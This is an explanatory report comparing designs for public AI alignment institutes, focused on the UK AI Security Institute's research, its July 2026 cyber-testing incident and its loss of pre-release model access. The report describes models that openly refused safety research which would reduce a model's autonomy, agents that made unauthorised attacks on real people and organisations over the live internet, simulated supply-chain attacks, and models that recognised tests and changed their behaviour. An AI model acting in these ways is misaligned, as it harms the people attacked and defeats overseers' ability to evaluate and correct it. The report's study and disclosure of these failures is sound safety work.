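# Organisational designs for public alignment research institutes: central laboratories, university networks and applied research societies

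## What public alignment institutes do, and what rigour and relevance mean

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It is part of AI safety, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats as covering all technical, organisational and regulatory efforts to prevent harm from AI. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own alignment teams. A public alignment research institute does or funds such research, and either gets most of its money from government or has a charter to serve the public.

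Most of these bodies are young. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank brief from 2024, found institutes or designated offices in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France and the European Union. Their funding already differed widely. Britain had committed £100 million, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024/25. Governments that want to build or rebuild such a body must decide whether to hire scientists directly, pay university groups, or set up institutes that sell part of their work. A common belief behind this decision is that an institute must trade careful science against useful science.

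### A proof and a test

Foundational work aims to explain or prove something general about AI systems, and has no immediate user. One example is the theory of AI debate. People train AI systems partly by judging their answers, but some answers are too long or too difficult for anyone to judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and narrow the dispute until a person can settle it. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value, the writer cites a software library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live product runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the change.

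A dishonest debater can exploit a known weakness in the method by breaking an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both sides know that one is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed rules to deal with this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and bet that its estimate is wrong in a particular direction. If neither system can locate the flaw in the argument, the estimator wins.

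The paper proves that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover when the two have comparable computation. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not overturn its conclusion. When a true answer has no stable argument, the rules reject it, which makes the method less useful but no less safe. The proof covers ideal play and does not establish whether training would lead real systems to play that way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further problem that even honest debaters may disclose information in the transcript that should stay private.

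Deployable work produces tests, tools, safeguards or standards that someone can use on current systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government laboratory. AI companies use their own models as research assistants, and an assistant with its own aims might secretly sabotage research meant to restrain it. The team tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated AI company, where another model played the users and the computer system. Some tasks involved making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some scenarios the model to be changed was the one being tested.

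An automatic grader looked for sabotage, and the researchers read a sample of the transcripts it flagged. Every transcript in the sample was a false alarm. But the snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to do safety research, for instance when it would reduce a model's autonomy.

### Why governments pay for work that companies also do

Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that tests the company's models for honesty and harmlessness and also designs the persona of Claude, its commercial assistant. The team's publications include an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, so companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. The case for public funding is that companies can withhold such findings and choose which questions to study. They may have little interest in a question that matters to a regulator or to a rival's customers.

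Competition makes this worse. Navaie points out that a company that pays outsiders to attack its safety claims takes on costs and delays that its rivals avoid. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, which would spread the cost of checking across the field.

Companies also hold the frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Outsiders need permission to study one before its public release, which is known as pre-release access. What they may see ranges from an ordinary user's view to the model's inner workings. In the sabotage test, AISI could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so it had less evidence for its clean result on GPT-5.

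Governments also need to be able to judge what companies tell them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety, evaluation and verification. It seems easier to set up an office than to staff it with people who can test a model.

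None of this transfers the models to the public. Even with public funding, an institute that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### Scoring rigour and relevance

Rigour is how well a result stands up to proof-checking, replication, expert criticism and testing on new systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that replication can mean either getting statistically similar numbers after rebuilding the method or reaching the same conclusion after varying the set-up. The second matters more for alignment, because developers replace their models within months and a finding that holds for only one model soon loses its value.

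Navaie has tried to measure rigour by scoring papers 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles, including transparency, independent verification and the tracking of uncertainty. In a separate pilot on ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28 per cent. A trial of the scoring scale on eight influential papers is harder to interpret because the text and the accompanying table disagree. Scores for independent verification are close to zero in every group of papers according to the text, but between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups according to the table.

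The scale mostly rewards good records, and a false result can have excellent records. A score for rigour as defined here has to look at what happened when people tried to break the result:

- 0 if nobody tried, or if it broke;
- 1 if its authors tried seriously and reported the outcome;
- 2 if people with no stake in it tried and it held.

Relevance is how far a result bears on a decision that a developer, user or government has to make, in time to affect it. It can have the same three steps:

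- 0 if nobody can name the decision;
- 1 if there is such a decision but the result came too late, or in a form the decision-maker could not use;
- 2 if the decision-maker had it in time and it could have changed the choice.

Neither score depends on whether the work is foundational or deployable, since those words describe what a project is for. AISI's sabotage test, for example, is deployable work done carefully. To check whether its simulation was realistic, the team took records of its own staff using Claude for programming, ran the same tasks through the simulation, and asked models to tell the two apart. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the sabotage scenarios themselves were easier to recognise as tests, and that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection. On this basis the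 test scores 1 for rigour. It comes close to a 2 for relevance because Anthropic could still have changed or held back the snapshot.

Much other deployable work is far less rigorous. A developer can run a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing language models, in an afternoon and still not know what the score means. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness".

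Foundational work varies in the same way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that can be interpreted separately. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) express some regret about that period. The team had measured progress by how accurately the parts added up to the original activity, but could not say what a better score implied about understanding. The team learned more once it tried the technique on concrete tasks, several of which the technique performed poorly.

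The debate theorem is a mathematical result, but it still needed outside readers to correct it. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, outside the two institutions where the work began, found the error, repaired the proof and are now co-authors.

Rigour also supports relevance. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that findings which fail to replicate cause overconfidence and so hinder policy, and a wrong answer that arrives on time may do more damage than no answer. But rigour and relevance compete for time and staff. A release date limits how many checks can be run, and the people running them cannot start the next project until they finish.

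### Stokes's classification, and a choice at Anthropic

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the American political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by two separate questions: whether it is meant to advance fundamental understanding, and whether it is meant to be useful. He objected to placing research on a single line from pure to applied. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, Thomas Edison invented only for practical use, and Louis Pasteur studied microbes for both reasons. Stokes named the quadrant that combines the two aims after Pasteur.

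In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from those words. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, though its output did not mention one. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team confirmed its findings with other methods.

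A single project can sometimes avoid the trade-off between rigour and relevance. But Stokes sorted projects by their aims, whereas rigour and relevance are properties of results, and a project that aims at both understanding and use can deliver neither. Stokes also picked Pasteur as an example in hindsight. A director with twenty researchers and forty proposals cannot know which proposals will deliver both, and still has to decide how many people to assign to questions with no obvious user.

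Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its research priorities on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning catch less. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and someone had to find out why. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think. Before the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

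DeepMind's team had made the same change a year earlier. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it still allows curiosity-driven work, but aims to limit each exploration to about two weeks and then looks for a concrete task to test the insight. Not everyone thinks the older goal of full understanding was out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, contends that the field misread its main evidence that networks are tangled. In one well-known type of image model, ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it holds up, two of the leading company teams moved away from full understanding just as it was becoming easier, and a public institute might have good reason to continue pursuing it.

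### Three designs and five questions

A central laboratory, such as AISI, is one organisation with its own staff, facilities and agenda, run by or for a government. The United States has a variant, the federally funded research and development center, which an agency pays for and an outside organisation runs. As a single employer, a central laboratory can negotiate access with companies and move a team onto a new model within days. It is also close to ministers, who can change its priorities just as quickly.

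In a university network, research groups stay in their universities and are linked by a shared institute or grant programme. Academics keep much of their freedom to choose problems and publish, and several groups can study the same question in different ways. The network is likely to work more slowly, and to have difficulty getting dozens of separate groups access to a model that a company wants to keep confidential.

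An applied research society is a public body of many institutes that must earn much of its budget from contracts. Germany's Fraunhofer Society is the model. The rest of the budget includes base funding, which is public money an institute receives without winning a contract or grant. Paying clients keep the work close to real decisions. In alignment, though, the most likely clients are the companies whose AI models need examining.

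Five questions make real institutes and detailed proposals of each kind comparable:

- Who sets the agenda? This decides whether anyone works on problems that companies neglect.
- Who pays, and on what terms? A grant that ends in two years rules out some foundational work from the start.
- What access do researchers have to frontier models? Without it, they may be testing systems that developers have already replaced.
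- Who controls publication? Outsiders can only check what they can read.
- What foundational and deployable work came out of it? An institute can have an admirable charter and little to show for it, so the results need scoring separately from the design.

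## The UK AI Security Institute: research inside a government department

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a central laboratory. The government employs its researchers, pays for their computers and broadly decides what they study. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park.

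The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and researchers. The department also decided that the institute would not be a regulator, so the institute can tell a company that its model is dangerous but cannot order the company to act.

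### A start-up in the civil service

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a start-up inside government. While it still belonged to DSIT, it reported funding of £66 million a year, priority use of a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million for grants to outside groups. The money comes through a departmental budget that ministers agree with the Treasury and Parliament. AISI's researchers therefore do not have to win contracts or grants to keep their jobs, but their positions depend on the continued support of the government of the day.

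AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Christopher Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The civil service normally fills jobs by open competition, which can take months, so hiring such people takes special arrangements. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, has supported urgent specialist recruitment for AISI.

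In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised that most offers to technical staff would fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a base salary and a technical allowance. AI companies pay more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government. AISI also advertises computing power and priority access to leading models, which probably make up for part of the lost salary for some researchers.

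In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, feared that the institute would lose momentum. Computer Weekly reported his estimate that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. Ruth Anderson, replying for the government, pointed to the role of Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

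The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake, mainly because three departments would have to coordinate work that one had handled. AISI stayed intact, but it moved to a different department under a new prime minister less than three years after it was founded, which would not happen to a university group.

### From safety to security

The government had already changed AISI's purpose before the move to the Cabinet Office changed who it answered to. On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the decision in *Letter AI Security Institute*, published by UK Parliament. Kyle wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He had therefore instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere,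 open or closed, and had set up a team within it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

The trade publication Computing reported in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* that AISI would narrow its work, dropping its focus on bias and free speech to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, objected to AISI's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), AI Now argued that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them for military purposes could endanger national security.

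The list of research areas that AISI published after the change is less narrow than the trade press expected. It omits bias but includes alignment, influence on people's views, and ways for society to cope with the spread of AI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in June 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was looking closely at alignment and that the government was supporting this work "in particular".

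Alignment research continued after the change of mandate and may even have gained from it, since governments rarely cut what they count as national security. Someone planning a five-year project at AISI would still have reason to worry, because Kyle could instruct the institute's scientists to follow the new priorities without persuading them that those priorities were right.

### Testing today's models and planning for later ones

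AISI divides its research into evaluations and solutions. Evaluations measure what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it could copy itself without permission. Solutions include alignment, safeguards against misuse, and control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if its aims are somewhat wrong. DSIT (2026) stated in its last annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

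In a recent comparison, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, whereas a company can monitor and restrict the use of a closed one. A government cybersecurity agency can therefore use the gap to estimate how long it has to prepare between a dangerous skill appearing in a closed model and spreading to open-weight ones.

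Alignment research at AISI looks further ahead. Irving is one of the authors of the proof that an honest AI debater can win under the prover-estimator rules. Four AISI researchers have also worked out where such a proof would fit in a decision about a real system. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of a safety case, the kind of structured argument that operators of nuclear plants make to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and goes on training it after putting it to work. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent is safe if four claims hold:

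- the agent has become good at the debate game;
- an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest;
- it does not become much less honest while in use;
- its job is one in which a few errors do no great harm.

The debate theorem supports the second claim, but only under ideal play. The first claim covers whether training produces anything close to ideal play, which mathematics alone cannot settle. Buhl and colleagues do not say that any current system meets all four conditions, and they list research problems that would have to be solved first.

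The theorem scores at least 1 for rigour because outsiders have already tested and corrected it. On its own it would score 0 for relevance, because it would be hard to name a decision that depends on it. The safety case links the theorem to a decision AI companies already face, which is whether to trust an AI agent with safety research. They cannot yet use the argument to make that decision, so the relevance score is 1.

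AISI's sabotage test addresses the same danger by observing what current models do. A company can act on the results now, but a model that hides its sabotage well could pass the test. A working safety case would cover that possibility too. Sharing an employer should make it easier for the two project teams to learn what each other needs, though it doesn't prove that they did.

### Inspect

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, a free, open-source program for testing language models. A tester gives it a set of tasks with correct answers, a procedure for the model to follow (which may include tools such as a web browser), and a rule for scoring the result. Because these parts are separate, the tester can run the same tasks on another company's model, or change the scoring rule, without rebuilding the test. Inspect also records each step the model takes, so others can read what it did.

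Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. DSIT calls it an international reference point for evaluations. Its adoption is good evidence of relevance, since people with their own deadlines and budgets chose it over writing something themselves. This adoption also supports the case for public funding, because a company can build a test system for its own models but has little reason to maintain one for its rivals and critics.

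Inspect helps with rigour in a more limited way. An evaluator in another country can rerun a British test exactly, which removes one common reason results fail to replicate. The software cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing, a problem Bean and colleagues found in many benchmarks. When most public evaluators rely on one program, an undetected error in it could affect all their results.

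Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to make Inspect the standard tool of a British industry that checks AI systems for clients. New firms would save the cost of building their own tools, and AISI would keep a role that does not depend on early access to models. The government would have to pay for maintenance every year, and the plan would widen AISI's remit beyond security research.

### The persuasion study

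AISI's best-known academic work is its study of how AI changes political opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Science*. The research team, which included Summerfield, came from universities as well as AISI.

The team ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models had personal information about the participant. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

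Tailoring messages to each person and using larger models both increased AI's persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. These methods worked largely by getting models to produce more information, but that information tended to become less accurate as persuasion increased.

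The study is unusually rigorous for work on language models. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, had enough participants to measure small differences, and repeated the comparison across many models and issues. A pattern found across 19 models is more likely to hold for the next one. The main weakness is that participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, while voters at home can end the chat whenever they like. The percentages also compare one kind of AI conversation with another, so they do not measure how many votes a campaign could change.

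Its relevance is harder to score. The results can help regulators and companies decide what to watch. They suggest that the main danger lies in how a model was trained and instructed, rather than in personalisation, for which limits on the use of personal data would be a natural response. A small group can retrain an open-weight model for persuasion without the largest computers. The paper appeared in December 2025, early enough to inform preparations for the 2026 elections. A score of 2 is therefore possible, although a regulator that cannot inspect a model's training would have had trouble acting on the findings.

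The study also came out ten months after AISI put the word "security" in its name. AISI probably would not have paid for 77,000 people to talk about politics if its work were limited to hacking and crime.

### The July 2026 incident

Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star in May 2026 that she lay awake worrying about how fast AI moves compared with governments. Two months later, AISI had to stop some of its work.

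On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. During a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without authorisation. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what an attacker with the same advantages could do. It disclosed the episode in August in its *Incident Report* (2026) and published a full technical report with it.

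AISI had run the test 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond its task in this way. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Neither company sells its model in the configuration AISI tested.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and the systems they run on. It published the details partly so that other laboratories could use them. The account is therefore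 a deployable result, and a timely one because AI companies had similar accidents that year.

Outside experts disagreed about how serious the failure was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the accidents at AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had different causes but all involved a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and praised the disclosure, but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

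Each is right about a different part of the test. Internet access had a scientific purpose, because a test without it could underestimate what an attacker can do. Leaving the agents unwatched had no scientific purpose and weakened the science, because when an agent wanders off its task, its score is meaningless unless someone notices.

It is unclear whether the monitoring was missing because AISI works quickly, but omitting it saved little time. AISI went about two months without its most sensitive cyber tests, in a year when the skills they measure were growing faster than ever. AISI's structure made the repair quick, because a single employer could pause the work, move several teams onto the problem and call in the national cybersecurity agency. A network of independent university groups would have struggled to do the same by October.

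### A letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November 2026 the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). It is the clearest case so far of the institute's research reaching the head of government. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

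The warning is based partly on AISI's measurements of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, counted in the time a human expert would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The forecast about control goes well beyond this trend, and the directors labelled it as a judgement.

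Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. In the letter, the directors called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement. Burnham then remarked that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed Burnham's remark to the letter, so its readers saw a less cautious statement than the directors had made.

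Burnham went on to propose four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for the public good. He said that conversations with AI companies and other leaders had also shaped his decision to speak. But AISI's advice reached a decision-maker who was about to act, which is the standard for a 2 on relevance. Few university groups could have got four pages of advice to the prime minister the day before a parliamentary hearing.

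The same closeness worries people who want AISI to be independent. Until the end of September 2026 Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's full-time adviser on AI. She remains its vice-chair and also advises the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister. People who move between these jobs know what ministers need to hear, but they may also learn which advice is unwelcome.

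Parliament has had a harder time arranging to meet AISI. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that Parliament did not expect public institutions to behave like this. AISI was dealing with its July incident for much of that time, which may explain some of the delay.

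In AISI's defence, it has published awkward things. It disclosed its own accident within weeks and named the models involved, and its researchers published the persuasion study in a scientific journal. The letter to Burnham is weaker evidence of independence, because it supported an argument he wanted to make. A better test of independence would be a warning that the prime minister did not want to publish.

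### Influence without legal power

The strongest criticism of AISI concerns its dependence on AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026, AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days after the White House intervened. That month, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

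Ministers have defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results. The government replied in June that developers give AISI early access because they respect it. Officials said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI was already helping companies find and fix weaknesses before release. A company may well be more open with a skilled adviser than with an inspector who can fine it. The voluntary system works best for flaws that the company also wants to fix. It gives the public little protection when a repair would delay an important product, which is when an outside check matters most.

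Legal power to make companies open their models would not remove every obstacle to judging the models' safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI, and argues that disclosure helps less as a system's capabilities outgrow those of its examiners. Recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's internal data may not show whether it is safe. Rost was the only person to rate the six cases and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it is right, AISI would still need the kind of alignment research its debate team does, even with that legal power.

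Burnham's principle of independent verification could strengthen AISI's position. It would let outside experts check whether developers are managing risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies' laboratories. He presented it as the start of a conversation, and AISI still has to ask developers for access.

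## How institutes reach frontier models, and the British interruption of 2026

A developer that agrees to give AISI access can offer anything from a customer's account to a copy of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three things an outside tester needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model comes in rough levels, and each level lets testers investigate questions they couldn't at the previous one.

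### From a customer's account to the training data

The public interface takes in text and returns an answer. Anyone with an account can use it, so every kind of public body has this access, down to a single university group. This is enough to study how a released model responds to users, such as how often it gives wrong medical advice. But when the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a researcher cannot tell whether it has the skill to do so.

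Testing a version with fewer safeguards helps to answer that question. Companies run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and actions, and they can switch these off for a tester. OpenAI did so for AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so GPT-6 Astra could not harm real people. It made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Such a test measures what a model attempts but does not show why. Among public bodies, government laboratories have received most of this access, and AISI has had it from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

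Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide the full text from customers. Testers who can read it can look for signs that the model noticed it was being tested or planned to mislead someone, but they cannot see any reasoning the model did not write down. AISI has had the full text from Anthropic but not always from OpenAI.

The next step is access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity (what the model computes from those numbers for a given input). With this access, a researcher can investigate whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic's own team did in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Weights and internal activity do not reveal which part of the training caused the behaviour. Universities can do this work on open-weight models if they have enough computing power. Company teams produce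 most of the published work of this kind on closed frontier models.

Companies have a fair reason to refuse to hand over weights, because each extra copy could be stolen. But their own copies may not be much safer. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

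Finally, the training data and the record of the training process can help researchers find out where a model's habit came from, or whether its training included the test questions. Researchers still cannot know from them how the model will act in a situation nobody has tried. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that only developers can supply facts such as where the data came from, and that they report them sparsely. Public bodies have this access mainly to models they trained themselves, such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Some proposals for an international laboratory would extend this access to frontier models.

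The deeper kinds of access could help to settle a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. In the cyber test that went wrong in July, AISI asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models realised they were being evaluated.

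Someone who sees only the models' actions would see the same good behaviour in both cases. A researcher with the weights could look for internal signs that a model had recognised the test, weaken them, and run the task again.

### How the interruption unfolded

At the start of August 2026, AISI's position looked strong. Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had pre-release access to almost every Western frontier model, a level of access that only the United States could match. The minister also said the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

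An executive order in June had already provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models, giving the US government access before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the threshold for including a model is classified. A directive citing national security followed ten days after the order, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid breaching it.

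The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the measure as a temporary export restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the government lifted for Fable 5 in July. In August the White House went through its framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it.

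On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had not happened before with an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

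The most likely explanation now seems to be one that Politico reported on 24 September. It said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

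Anthropic appears to have complied. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI's conduct is less clear. It had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. Both companies launched further models on 22 September, and neither answered when Kelly asked them to confirm the reports (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

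| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, approved partners only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Yes, with cyber classifiers off |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly not, but unconfirmed |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher, summarising the British press, credits lobbying by Narayan for the reversal and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could access again.

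Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the news of the reversal.

### What AISI could still study

Most of AISI's research could continue. Neither working on the theory of debate nor maintaining Inspect requires an unreleased model. AISI could use Claude Opus 5.5 from the day of its launch, with the safeguards on, like any other customer. It also had its results on GPT-6 Astra, which it published on 28 September.

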